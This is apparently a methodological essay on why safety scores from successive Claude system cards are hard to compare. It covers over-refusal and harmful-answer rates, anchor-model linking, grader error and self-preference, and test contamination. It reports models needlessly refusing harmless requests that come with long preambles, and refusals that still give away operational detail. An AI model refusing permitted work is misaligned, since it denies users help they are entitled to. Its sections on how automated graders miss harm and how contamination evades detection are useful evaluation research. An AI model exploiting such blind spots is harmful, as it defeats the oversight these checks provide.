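| Opus 4.5 | 99.69% | 0.83% | 99.28% | 0.83% |
| Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 0.68% | 99.18% | 0.04% |

The comparison between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 depends on the test set. On the standard set, Opus 4.6 helps with harmful requests less often but refuses needlessly more often. On the harder set, it is a large Pareto improvement over Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest over-refusal rate of the four models on the standard set and the highest on the harder set.

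The d′ calculation from the first section shows a sharper contrast between the two prompt sets. If every harmless response counts as a refusal, d′ on the standard set is about 5.2 for both models, which would suggest that Opus 4.6 is only more cautious. On the harder set, d′ rises from about 3.5 for the earlier model to 5.8 for Opus 4.6, which would mean that Opus 4.6 is far better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Values this close to the ceiling are imprecise, but rounding doesn't explain a difference of more than two units.

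Language cannot explain the reversal, because on the English part of the standard set, Opus 4.6 still has a higher harmless response rate than Sonnet 4.5 (99.11% against 98.60%) and refuses more harmless requests (0.37% against 0.04%).

The explanation seems to be how the models react to a long preamble. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a detailed justification as a possible attempt to fake legitimacy, while Opus 4.6 focused on the request itself. In one example, a user who claimed to be a medical student spent several paragraphs describing a hospital presentation, then asked which symptoms doctors look for after chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined, citing the detailed set-up as one reason, while Opus 4.6 answered. Extended thinking reduced Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate on the harder harmless prompts from 11.69% to 5.32%.

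Nearly all the added difficulty in the harder set was in its harmless half, for models that tend to refuse requests that come with long explanations. The harmful half was hardly more difficult than the standard English prompts, and Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on it (99.18% against 99.11%).

Which verdict matters to a buyer depends on how the buyer's users write. Suppose that a share p of their harmless questions come with preambles like those in the harder set, and that the rest resemble the standard English prompts. The over-refusal rates, in percent, would be:

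Sonnet 4.5: 0.04 × (1 − p) + 8.50 × p

Opus 4.6: 0.37 × (1 − p) + 0.04 × p

These are equal when p, the share of questions with such a preamble, is about 3.8%. Opus 4.6 refuses fewer harmless questions overall when p is higher than that, and Sonnet 4.5 does when p is lower. The share is probably well above 3.8% in a hospital whose staff paste in case notes, and probably below it for a public search box.

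Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 0.10 points on the harmful half of the harder set. The difference was statistically significant, but Anthropic found no meaningful difference in safety when it examined the responses. The set has so many prompts that even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. The margins of error may also be too narrow. They are about the size they would be if every prompt were independent, but many of the prompts were versions of one another, and a model that misjudges one version will often misjudge the rest.

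Sonnet 4.6, released later in February, scored 99.40% on the harmful half of the harder set and refused only 0.18% of the harmless half. Anthropic retired the set in May, after less than four months, because recent models were at or near the ceiling on both halves and it added little to the smaller original sets. The company's policy experts would instead keep updating the standard prompts to reflect new threats and real use.

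That is a sensible way to look for new faults, but the later cards give no comparable score for harmless questions with long preambles. The harder set had shown the largest difference in either half of the February comparison. Even a set that every current model passes can still show if a later model gets worse, and Anthropic defended its nearly saturated standard set on those grounds in February. Sonnet 5 refuses more standard harmless prompts than Sonnet 4.6, but a customer can't tell from the later cards whether it also refuses more harmless questions with long preambles.

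By the summer, the harmful half of the standard test again left room for improvement. The best API score in the Anthropic table for June was 97.71%, down from 99.69% in February. The harmless half was still saturated for some models. Fable 5 and Mythos Preview both refused only 0.01% of harmless requests, so the test could show if a successor had become worse at recognising them, but not if it had become better.

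Evaluators can decline to draw a conclusion from a saturated test. In September, Anthropic classified a result on simulated influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated. Similarly, if two models both refuse almost nothing, it would be reasonable not to conclude from this that they are equally helpful.

### When another model writes the prompts

In multi-turn tests, a language model writes most of the prompts during the test. Policy experts first specify what a simulated user wants, how they behave and which tactics they try, and the model then plays that user. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used 98 such test cases in 10 risk areas and ran each one ten times, varying details such as the user's persona and tone.

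The model that plays the user is part of the test. In February it was Claude Opus 4.1. In May, Anthropic replaced it with Opus 4.6, which made the simulated users noticeably more sophisticated and persuasive. It changed the grader and adjusted a few grading rubrics at the same time, so nobody can tell from the scores how much of any shift came from the change of user model.

The shift was large in at least one area. Sonnet 4.6 handled 98% (±4 points) of conversations about suicide and self-harm appropriately in its own February card, but 74% (±9) on the API in the June card. Comparing the February score with Sonnet 5's 63% (±10) in June would suggest a drop of 35 points between generations. The two models' June scores differ by only 11 points, which could be chance given the margins of error. Sonnet 4.6 still had the highest API score in the June table, so its rank changed less than its percentage.

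On child safety conversations, Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% in February, 95% in May and 92% in June, and the differences are within the margins of error. A correction based on the self-harm results would have been badly wrong here, which is a reason to compare editions one subject at a time.

The multi-turn tests changed at other releases too. Anthropic added child safety cases for Opus 4.6, substantially revised the tracking and surveillance cases for Sonnet 5, and added a set on election integrity for Opus 5. The company has said it doesn't intend these tests as static benchmarks, so the scores from successive cards don't form a reliable trend.

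Two models tested with the same simulated user can still receive different prompts after the first message, because the user's replies depend on what the model has just said. A model that refuses early may face several rounds of persuasion, while the conversation may take a different direction if the model helps early. This is realistic, but it adds noise, and repeating each case averages out only some of it.

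In a prefilled conversation, the tester supplies the whole exchange up to a certain point and scores only what the model does next, so every model faces the same history. Anthropic uses this method in one of its self-harm tests, which draws on anonymised conversations from user feedback and checks whether the model corrects its course. However, a model may have to continue from replies it would never have given, so a good test would also include conversations in which the model writes all its own replies.

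### Re-scoring and common prompts

The best remedy for a changed test is to re-score the older model by running or grading it again on the new edition. This accounts for new prompts, languages and graders together, so nobody has to work out which of them moved the score. Anthropic produced most of the older models' scores in its Opus 4.8 card this way, and warns under the tables that they may differ from earlier scores.

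Re-scoring helps only with the models a developer chooses to include. Opus 4.7 is in the May table but not the June table, although some customers were presumably still using it in June and deciding whether to move to Sonnet 5. Sonnet 4.5 was already missing from the May table.

A developer can make such gaps less serious by leaving a block of old prompts, say a quarter of them, unchanged in each new edition and reporting the scores on that block separately. Readers can then directly compare any two models that have answered the block, even if the models never appear in the same table, provided that the grader and settings also stay the same. The developer can still update the rest of the test to cover new threats. The block needs a mix of easy and difficult prompts, because saturated prompts alone would show no difference between models. Old prompts are also more likely to be in training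 data, so the developer has to keep the block private and eventually replace it, with some overlap between the old block and the new.

### Linking two editions through anchor models

Without a shared table or common prompts, a reader can still estimate how much the difficulty changed between editions by using models that were tested on both, called anchor models. Exam boards use a similar method, called linking, to make marks from different years comparable. They estimate the change in difficulty from questions that appear in both years' papers or from people who sat both.

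Simply subtracting percentage points works badly near the ceiling. A test that costs one model two points cannot cost the same to a model that gives harmful help only 1% of the time unless its share of harmful answers triples. Log-odds behave better. For a harmless response rate p, written as a fraction,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the Rasch model, which is common in educational testing, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. If every question becomes harder by the same amount, everyone's log-odds fall by that amount. This is only an approximation for an average over many different prompts, but it is a reasonable place to start.

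Three models have API scores in both the May and June cards:

| Anchor model | May 2026 | June 2026 | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 98.18% (3.988) | 97.71% (3.753) | −0.235 |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.98% (3.882) | 97.46% (3.647) | −0.234 |
| Mythos Preview | 97.23% (3.558) | 95.86% (3.142) | −0.416 |

The first two agree closely. A shift of −0.235 means that the odds of a harmful answer rose by about 26%. The same shift can be applied to Opus 4.7, which has only a May score:

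1. Its May score of 97.43% gives log-odds of 3.635.
2. Subtracting 0.235 gives 3.400.
3. Converting back, 1 / (1 + e^−3.400) is 0.968, or about 96.8%.

Opus 4.7 would therefore have scored about 96.8% on the June edition, if it drifted as the two anchors did.

The near-perfect agreement between the shifts for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is partly luck. The published margins of error imply an uncertainty of about 0.08 on each shift, so the two could easily have differed by 0.1. On claude.ai, the same two models' scores changed by −0.26 and −0.38 between the same cards. With the API margins included, the estimate for Opus 4.7 ranges from roughly 96.5% to 97.0%, but this doesn't account for the possibility that its score drifted differently from those of the anchors.

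Mythos Preview's shift differs from those of the other two anchors by more than the margins can explain, and a change in its settings may explain the difference. In May, Anthropic averaged the model's results with and without thinking, but in June it reported only the results with thinking. The margins are consistent with this explanation. Mythos Preview's margin grew from 0.14 to 0.24 points, about what one would expect if the number of responses had halved, while the other two anchors' margins hardly grew.

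Mythos Preview therefore can't serve as an anchor, because its shift mixes a change in the test with a change in the model's settings. This does not prove that the thinking mode caused the discrepancy. It could have done so only if thinking made Mythos Preview less harmless. In February, thinking raised the harmless response rate of all four models on the standard set, although it lowered Haiku 4.5's rate on the harder set. If thinking also made Mythos Preview more harmless, the test became even harder for that model than the raw shift suggests.

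The refreshed prompts may have lowered some models' scores more than others. Almost all of Mythos Preview's earlier deficit against Opus 4.6 came from questions about illegal drugs, so an edition with more drug prompts, or harder ones, would lower its score more than most. Drugs were also the weakest subject for Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 improved on it there by about 10 points. Opus 4.7's score may therefore have shifted more like Mythos Preview's than like those of the two anchors, which would affect the estimate.

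Using Mythos Preview's shift instead of theirs lowers the estimate for Opus 4.7 from 96.8% to 96.2%. Sonnet 5 scored 96.65% on the June edition, so which of the two models looks more harmless depends on the choice of anchor, and linking can't show which one is. Linking each policy area separately would be more convincing, but it requires scores by area from both editions.

The link between the February and May tables is weaker still, because Sonnet 4.6 is the only model in both. Its log-odds fell by 1.09 between them, more than four times the later shift. The same correction would put Opus 4.6 at about 98.9% on the May edition, compared with 97.98% for Opus 4.8. This is weak evidence of a real decline from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, since there is no second anchor to check the correction against and the new grader may have shifted different models' scores by different amounts.

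Over-refusal needs a separate link between the May and June results. The API rates of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 changed by no more than 0.01 percentage points between those months, so the best guess is that Opus 4.7's rate of 0.31% would also have stayed about the same. The calculation is unreliable for models that refuse almost nothing. Mythos Preview's drop from 0.05% to 0.01% is a large shift in log-odds but a difference of only four requests in 10,000.

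### Models that nobody can run again

An old model can be re-scored only if testers still have access to it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have no scores on the surveillance test that Anthropic revised in June because both models were withdrawn. Their scores on the unchanged parts of the test could stay in the tables. A reader could only estimate their scores on the revised part by linking, and a substantial rewrite may have changed what the test measures as well as how hard it is.

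Outside researchers have this problem more often, since they lose access whenever a company retires a model from its API. Models with openly published weights are safer anchors because anyone can keep a copy. Before retiring a closed model, the developer can run it on unpublished prompts reserved for later editions of the test. The developer can also save the model's responses to the current test and regrade them if only the grader changes, but those responses don't help with prompts the model was never given.

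## Whether the grader changed or errs differently on different models

Even when the prompts stay the same, a score depends on the grader. People are too slow to grade thousands of responses for every release, so developers usually use a language model instead. If a developer replaces the grader, every score can change even though the assistants are the same.

For the Opus 4.8 card in May 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader of single-turn requests, both harmful and harmless. The old grader tended to give scores near the ends of the scale. The new one used the middle more, and Anthropic says it therefore caught moderate violations that the old one may have passed as harmless.

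Sonnet 4.6's share of harmful answers had nearly tripled since February, but Anthropic had also refreshed the prompts. If the new grader caused the whole rise, and neither grader flagged harmless answers as harmful, the old grader had caught only about a third as many harmful answers as the new one would have. If the new prompts caused the whole rise, the two graders may have been equally good. The published scores fit either explanation or any mix of the two.

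Sonnet 4.6's score fell again between May and June, when Anthropic announced no new grader, so routine updates can move a score. The drop doesn't show how much the prompts had contributed in the months before.

To separate the two causes, a reader would need four scores for the same model:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | Published in February | Missing |
| New prompts | Missing | Published in May |

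The difference between the two scores in the top row would be the effect of the grader on the old prompts. Anthropic could have filled the gap in that row by having Opus 4.6 grade the February responses, if it had kept them. The effect might be different in the bottom row. For example, if the new prompts drew out more half-helpful answers, a grader that catches moderate violations would change the score more there.

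Anthropic also changed the grader for harmless requests, but Sonnet 4.6's over-refusal rate barely moved. One likely reason is that a plain refusal is easier to recognise than a moderate violation.

### What grading errors do to a score

A grader can miss a harmful response or flag a harmless one. Let a be the true harmful rate, meaning the share of responses that really are harmful. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful responses that the grader catches, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Then, on average,

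observed harmful rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The first term is the real harm that the grader caught and the second is its false alarms. The published harmless response rate is 100% minus the total.

Suppose that 2% of a model's responses are harmful and the grader never flags a harmless one. A grader that catches half of the harmful responses gives the model a harmless response rate of 99.0%, and one that catches 90% gives it 98.2%. Switching from the first grader to the second makes the model appear nearly twice as harmful, even though its responses are the same.

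False alarms matter more when harm is rare. If 200 of 100,000 responses (0.2%) are harmful, a grader with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 998 harmless ones, so about 85% of its flags are false alarms. The model's true harmless response rate is 99.8%, but the measured rate is 98.8%. If the next model gives harmful help half as often, the measured rate rises by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the developer could easily mistake a large improvement for noise.

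A false positive rate of 1% may be too high for some subjects. In June, Anthropic's grader flagged none of Opus 4.8's responses to harmful requests about child safety, so it can't have raised any false alarms there. Errors are more likely on subjects such as illegal drugs, where a response may discourage use and still contain practical advice. An overall error rate can therefore be inaccurate for the subject that caused most of a change in the score.

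### One grader can still treat two models differently

Re-scoring the older model with the new grader solves part of the problem. If the grader has the same TPR and FPR on both models, then

observed difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

If the grader's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same on both models, and TPR is higher than FPR, its errors shrink the gap between the models' scores but leave them in the right order. The order can be wrong if the grader makes more mistakes on one model than on the other.

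Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with two equally safe systems. An attack really succeeds half the time against each, and the grader is 80% accurate on each. Yet the grader reports a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. Those figures imply the following error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
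| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The grader mostly misses successful attacks on System A and mostly raises false alarms on System B. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts both mistakes equally. It is even less informative for the single-turn tests in system cards. If only 2% of responses are harmful, a grader that passes everything is 98% accurate.

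The same reasoning shows how much the grader's error rates would have to differ between models to explain a published gap. In the June table, Sonnet 5 gave harmful answers to 3.35% of requests on the API and Sonnet 4.6 to 2.29%. With no false positives, the two models could be equally harmful if the grader caught 90% of Sonnet 5's harmful answers but only about 62% of Sonnet 4.6's. If it caught the same share for both, its false positive rate would have to be about 1.1 points higher on Sonnet 5. Anthropic's harmlessness tables give no error rates for the grader, so readers can't rule out either explanation. But Anthropic traced the drop mainly to specific dosing advice about illegal drugs, so it's more likely that at least part of the drop was real.

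There is evidence that graders err more on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders, one using fixed rules and one using GPT-4, often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite a finding that measured attack success fell as responses got longer, which they think grading errors may explain.

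Length and style have changed across recent Claude models. Anthropic's reviewers found that Opus 4.8's refusals were longer and more elaborate than Opus 4.7's, and that some revealed more than they needed to. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 explained why a request was a problem more often than Opus 4.8 did, and its longer replies sometimes gave more operational detail. In one case, it explained its refusal to help with coordinated fake posting so fully that the user could have learned how platforms detect it. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request about drugs and then give related practical detail.

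A grader could err on such responses in either direction. It might miss harmful detail that follows a refusal in the first sentence, which lowers its TPR. Or it might flag a harmless explanation because it discusses the dangerous subject at length, which raises its FPR. A one-sentence refusal leaves little room for either error. If a new model explains its refusals more than the old one did, a gap between their scores could come from the models' behaviour, the grader's errors, or both.

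The May grader change probably affected models unequally for the same reason. A model that always either refuses flatly or complies fully would score about the same with both graders, but one that refuses and then gives away some detail would score worse with the new grader, because moderate violations occur in responses of that kind.

#### Graders from the developer's own family

Anthropic's graders are themselves Claude models, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour their own output. If a Claude grader were equally lenient with every Claude model, all the scores would be too high, but the models' ranking would usually stay the same. A comparison between generations is distorted when the grader favours the models most like itself.

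Sonnet 4.6 had the highest harmless response rate on the API in both the May and June tables. It came out in the same month as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic introduced as the grader in May. Self-preference by the grader could explain the result, but Sonnet 4.6 may also have been less harmful. Labels from people, or from a grader in another model family, would help distinguish between these explanations.

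*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, makes a related criticism of Anthropic's wider alignment assessment. The assessment's evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The post concludes that some of the verdicts are stated with more confidence than the methods justify, but it doesn't conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

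### How often graders are wrong

The largest recent audit of harm graders is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which uses 6,642 human labels. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark to four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, either directly or with one of four attacks. People then labelled only the responses that an automatic grader had flagged, from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A label of 3 or more counted as harmful. The labellers judged whether the model was complying, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful.

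They found only 1,437 (22%) of the flagged responses harmful. (The paper mistakenly gives 22% as the harmless share.) The researchers then tested four other graders on a balanced subset of 2,746 responses, where guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was below 60%, and accuracy varied with the model that wrote the responses. On direct requests, one grader was right about 45% of the time on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on those from the largest Gemma model.

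Moving the threshold at which a grader calls something harmful didn't help much. On the Llama responses, one grader scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, so no threshold could separate the two well.

The researchers left out everything the first grader had passed, which would have included most of the obvious refusals, and kept the cases most likely to cause confusion. The figures therefore don't show that graders are close to guessing on an ordinary test. The audit shows how graders handle suspicious-looking responses, but not how much harm the first grader missed. The tested models were also fairly small, and the graders were specialised classifiers rather than frontier models with detailed rubrics. Even outside this setting, a grader validated on one model's responses may do worse on another's.

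Using several graders helped less than one might expect. On some requests the four graders agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong. When three graders were all wrong about a response, the fourth was much more likely than usual to be wrong too, so their mistakes were far from independent.

Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. Attack tests often count a request as a success if the grader flags any one of many responses. With a false positive rate of 1%, a model that gives 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The attack in the audit that relied most on repetition made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it had the highest success rate, but after the researchers corrected for false alarms it had the lowest. Two models' scores are therefore not comparable if one faced more attempts per request, even if the grader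 has the same error rate on both.

#### Two graders on the same responses

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an evaluator changes graders. It gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the same 190 responses and the same instructions. Each grader chose among five labels, including full compliance, partial compliance and two kinds of refusal. The graders agreed on 83.7% of the responses, but in all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o chose that label and GPT-5.2 chose a lower one. As a result, GPT-4o labeled 12.1% of the responses as full compliance and GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7%.

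An evaluator who switched graders from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 would have reported about 60% less full compliance for the same responses. Anthropic describes its new grader as catching more harm than the old one, so we can't assume that newer graders always shift scores in the same direction.

Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 as the grader instead of GPT-4o, partly because GPT-4o also wrote the attacks and was one of the models under test. They compared GPT-5.2's labels with their own on 140 responses, including extra examples of the rare labels. GPT-5.2 identified 94% of the responses that the researchers labeled full compliance, but they agreed with only 58% of its full-compliance labels. After they reweighted the sample to match the real mix of responses, GPT-5.2 was 98% accurate at separating full compliance from everything else. Accuracy could be this high despite the 58% agreement because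 full compliance was rare.

Some of those "errors" are disagreements about where the boundary between labels lies. Two people independently labelled 50 of the responses, and their agreement on full compliance had a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody could verify that a grader matches a human standard more closely than people do themselves.

GPT-5.2 recognised 85% of direct refusals but only 51% of indirect ones, in which a model avoids helping without explicitly refusing. The sample was small, but if a new model redirects people where the old one refused directly, the grader is likely to mislabel more of the new model's responses.

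Whether a grader counts partial compliance can also change which model looks safer. Under an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash complied fully at almost the same rate, 28% and 27%. Including partial compliance raised the rates to 73% and 83%. If a new grader starts counting moderate violations, two models that had looked equal could get different scores.

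### Correcting a score for grading errors

The simplest remedy is to save every response and have the new grader regrade the old ones. This isolates the effect of the grader because the prompts and responses are the same. It would also have helped with Anthropic's multi-turn tests, where the company changed the simulated user and the grader together in May. Opus 4.6 could have graded the older conversations, and any remaining change in scores would then have come from the new simulated users, the new prompts or the adjusted rubrics.

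But regrading shows only that two graders differ, not which one is right. If the new grader applies a different definition of harm from the written policy, it will repeat that mistake on the saved responses. A second grader from another model family is a useful check, though how often the graders agree may depend on how easy the test is. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with WildGuard, an open classifier built on a Mistral model. The two agreed about full compliance 98.3% of the time on 1,175 direct requests, but only 62.1% on 290 responses from multi-turn attacks, partly because WildGuard also counted partial compliance as harmful.

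#### Human labels for each model

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each tested model, which requires human labels for each model's responses. Almost all of the responses are harmless, so labelling every response the grader flagged and a sample of those it passed is more efficient than labelling a random sample of all responses.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses and the grader flags 200. People label all 200 and find that 150 are harmful. They also label 1,000 of the remaining 9,800 and find 2 that the grader missed. The estimate is then:

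1. Harmful responses that the grader caught: 150.
2. Harmful responses that it missed: 2 / 1,000 × 9,800, or about 20.
3. True harmful rate: 170 / 10,000, or 1.7%.

The grader's figure was 2.0%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the missed responses, because two cases in a thousand is very little evidence. Given a 95% interval for the share the grader missed, the true rate could be between about 1.5% and 2.2%. If the older model's rate is just as uncertain, a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point between the two models means little, even with 1,200 human labels for each. The labellers could narrow the range by checking more of the responses with middling scores, where misses are most likely, and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

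#### Inverting the formula

If the grader's error rates are known from earlier labels, the formula from the start of the section can be solved for the true rate:

a = (observed harmful rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists correct for imperfect diagnostic tests in the same way. If the observed rate is 2.0%, the true positive rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 0.5%, the true rate is about 1.7%, as in the example above.

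The corrected rate is very sensitive to the FPR when harm is rare. If the FPR were 1%, the true rate would be 1.1%, and with no false alarms it would be 2.2%. Estimating an FPR of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,000 labelled harmless responses. The correction works much better on difficult tests. If the grader flags 40% of conversations, an FPR of 0.5% gives a true rate of 44.1% and an FPR of 1% gives 43.8%. The correction fails when the TPR and FPR are nearly equal, as they would be for a grader that is close to guessing, because the formula then divides by almost zero.

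The error rates used to correct a model's score must also be measured on that model. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, averaging the two systems' error rates gives a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%. Correcting both scores with those averages changes them from 46% and 60% to about 38% and about 62%. The two systems are equally safe, but the correction widens the gap between their scores from 14 points to 23.

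*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a shorter method, multiplying the observed rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. This removes false alarms but ignores misses. Precision also depends on the model's harmful rate, even if the grader's TPR and FPR stay the same. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, precision is 65% for an older model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time and 15% for a successor that does so 0.2% of the time. Applying the older model's precision to the successor would give a harmful rate of nearly 0.8%, about four times the true figure.

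### Detecting a change in the grader

A grader can also change without the evaluator knowing. Many evaluators use a grader model through an API, and the provider may update it. Someone may also edit the grading instructions and forget to record the change. The evaluator then attributes the difference in scores to the assistant.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes checking the current grader by having it rescore a fixed set of human-labeled responses at regular intervals. The set serves a similar purpose to the anchor models in the previous section, except that here the responses themselves are frozen. Since neither the responses nor the human labels change, a lasting shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the labels must come from the grader.

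The statistics have to allow for repeated checking, because someone who keeps running an ordinary significance test will eventually get a false alarm. Li's method works like a series of bets that the gap has changed:

1. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets part of it each time the grader scores a fixed response again.
2. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the money doesn't grow on average.
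3. The chance that a fair series of bets ever multiplies the money by 100 is at most 1 in 100.

In one experiment, Li looked for upward and downward shifts on five rating scales, which required ten series of bets. An alarm at 100 units therefore limited the total chance of a false alarm to 10%, however long the monitoring lasted. When Li repeated an ordinary test after every new score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

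Li tested the method on a real change of grader, from one version of Google's Gemini to another, which raised average ratings by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 fixed responses and frequent checks, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 responses and a quarter as many checks, it did so in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Detection was slow even with 200 responses, typically taking about 500 items.

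Those experiments used ratings of helpfulness and summary quality, so the numbers may not carry over to harm. Testing once per release is also easier than monitoring continuously, because the old and new graders can both mark the whole fixed set at once. With 200 harmful responses, a rise in TPR from 50% to 90% would be obvious, because the grader would catch about 180 instead of 100. A rise in FPR from 0.2% to 0.6% would be almost impossible to detect with 200 harmless responses, because the expected number of false alarms would rise only from 0.4 to 1.2. Yet that rise would lower a published harmless response rate by about 0.4 percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences between recent models.

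A fixed set of responses also becomes less representative as new models respond differently. A set taken from models that refused in one sentence can show that the grader still handles short refusals as before, but not how well it handles a later model that explains its refusals over several paragraphs. The developer should therefore add newly labelled responses from each generation and report the grader's errors on them separately, while keeping the old ones to check for drift.

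## Whether the models have learned or can recognise the test

A comparison can mislead even when the prompts, grader and settings stay the same, because the newer model's training data may contain the test prompts or close copies of them, a problem researchers call contamination. Older models often lack this advantage. XSTest appeared in 2023 and OR-Bench in 2024, so a model trained before 2023 learned from neither, while a model trained after both appeared may have learned from both. Re-scoring the older model corrects for a new test or grader, but not for contamination.

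Suppose a new model would refuse 10% of harmless requests that it has never seen. Forty percent of the harmless test prompts leaked into its training data, and it now answers all of those. If the leaked prompts were no harder than the rest, then

measured over-refusal rate = (1 − share leaked) × true rate = 0.6 × 10% = 6%

No harmful prompts leaked, so the harmless response rate doesn't change, whereas it would fall if the model had simply become less cautious. On the plot of the two scores, the model's dot moves straight to the left, as it would after a real Pareto improvement. Calculating d′ doesn't help either. If the model refuses 95% of harmful requests, the leak raises d′ from 2.93 to 3.20, which looks like better discrimination.

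The error is larger if the hardest prompts leaked. If the model would have refused 20% of the leaked prompts and 3.3% of the others, its true refusal rate is still 10%, but the measured rate is 2%.

Leaked harmful prompts would similarly inflate the harmless response rate. But the harmless prompts are probably at greater risk, because a public list of innocent questions that sound alarming is useful training data for anyone trying to reduce over-refusal.

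### Copies, near-copies and the general pattern

If a model has been trained only on the exact test prompts, it may answer them and still refuse a slightly reworded version. Training on near-copies, such as paraphrases, translations or the same question about a different object, extends the improvement to a slightly wider range of prompts. A developer may also train on the general pattern of harmless requests that contain alarming words, without using anything from the test.

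Training on the pattern is legitimate if the model learns to judge requests better. A model would show this by refusing fewer harmless requests that other people wrote by another method, while still refusing harmful requests that use the same words. A model that has only learned to treat short questions with violent verbs as safe would fail to refuse the harmful ones. Even legitimate training can make a score less representative. A model trained on XSTest's ten types of question will probably improve more on those types than on ones the test leaves out, so the score will exaggerate the overall improvement.

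Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) give an example of training on the pattern in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They used reinforcement learning to teach a small Qwen model to reason about safety before answering. In the version trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a quarter of the total came from the easier part of OR-Bench. Including these prompts reduced over-refusal on XSTest without weakening the model's defence against attacks. The improvement carried over to a test that other people had built differently, so it looks like real learning. However, both tests rely heavily on alarming words, and the model's score on OR-Bench itself would now mean little.

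#### Training with and without XSTest

The same paper directly compares models trained with and without XSTest. Kim and colleagues wanted to compare their model with two existing ones, based on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, that used a defence called circuit breakers. This trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. The developers of those two models had put XSTest prompts in the "retain" data, the examples on which training should leave a model's behaviour unchanged, so XSTest was no longer a fair test of either model. Kim and colleagues retrained both from the same starting points with the same settings, leaving out only the XSTest prompts.

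Without XSTest in training, the Llama model answered slightly fewer of the safe XSTest questions and the Mistral model answered far fewer. The researchers plot these results but give no exact figures. They attribute the differences to contamination, but the XSTest prompts may also have kept the original Mistral model from learning to produce gibberish as a defence, as the retrained model did. Gibberish leaves harmless questions unanswered as well as harmful ones, so preventing it would be a benefit of the training rather than memorisation. Testing both versions on new questions of the same kind would help to separate the two effects.

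The Llama result is easier to interpret, and including XSTest in training made little difference there. How much a leak inflates a score therefore seems to depend on the model and on how the training used the prompts.

### Why a clean contamination check proves little

A developer can search its training data for test prompts, which finds exact copies but can miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders usually can't repeat this search, so they have to look for signs in the model's behaviour. Many detection methods rely on a model's tendency to assign higher probabilities to its answers on questions it has seen.

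Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that later training can remove this sign while much of the inflated score remains. They took six maths and science tests and included half of the questions, with worked solutions, in the training data of two open models. They then continued with reinforcement learning on other questions. The results for the Qwen model were:

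| | Average score before reinforcement learning | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without test questions | 38.4% | 40.5% |
| Trained with test questions | 47.2% | 45.6% |

The contaminated model's advantage shrank from about nine points to five, but the contamination also became harder to detect. The researchers measured how often a detector ranked a question the model had seen above one it had not, where guessing gives 50%. The average for three methods that use only the model's own probabilities fell from 73% to 58%. The best method, which also needs knowledge of the training data, fell from 89% to 80%. With more reinforcement learning, the three simpler methods did about as well as guessing.

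The cause seems to be clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one training step can change the model. One detector's score fell by 14 points with clipping, but by only about two when the researchers turned clipping off.

They also contaminated several finished reasoning models as a last training step. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, yet most detectors did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it had never seen, so confidence no longer distinguished those from the questions it had seen.

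None of these experiments involved refusals, and the models were small. But Kim and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning algorithm for their safety training, which could plausibly hide contamination of a refusal test in the same way. Failing to detect contamination is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

### The case for fresh prompts

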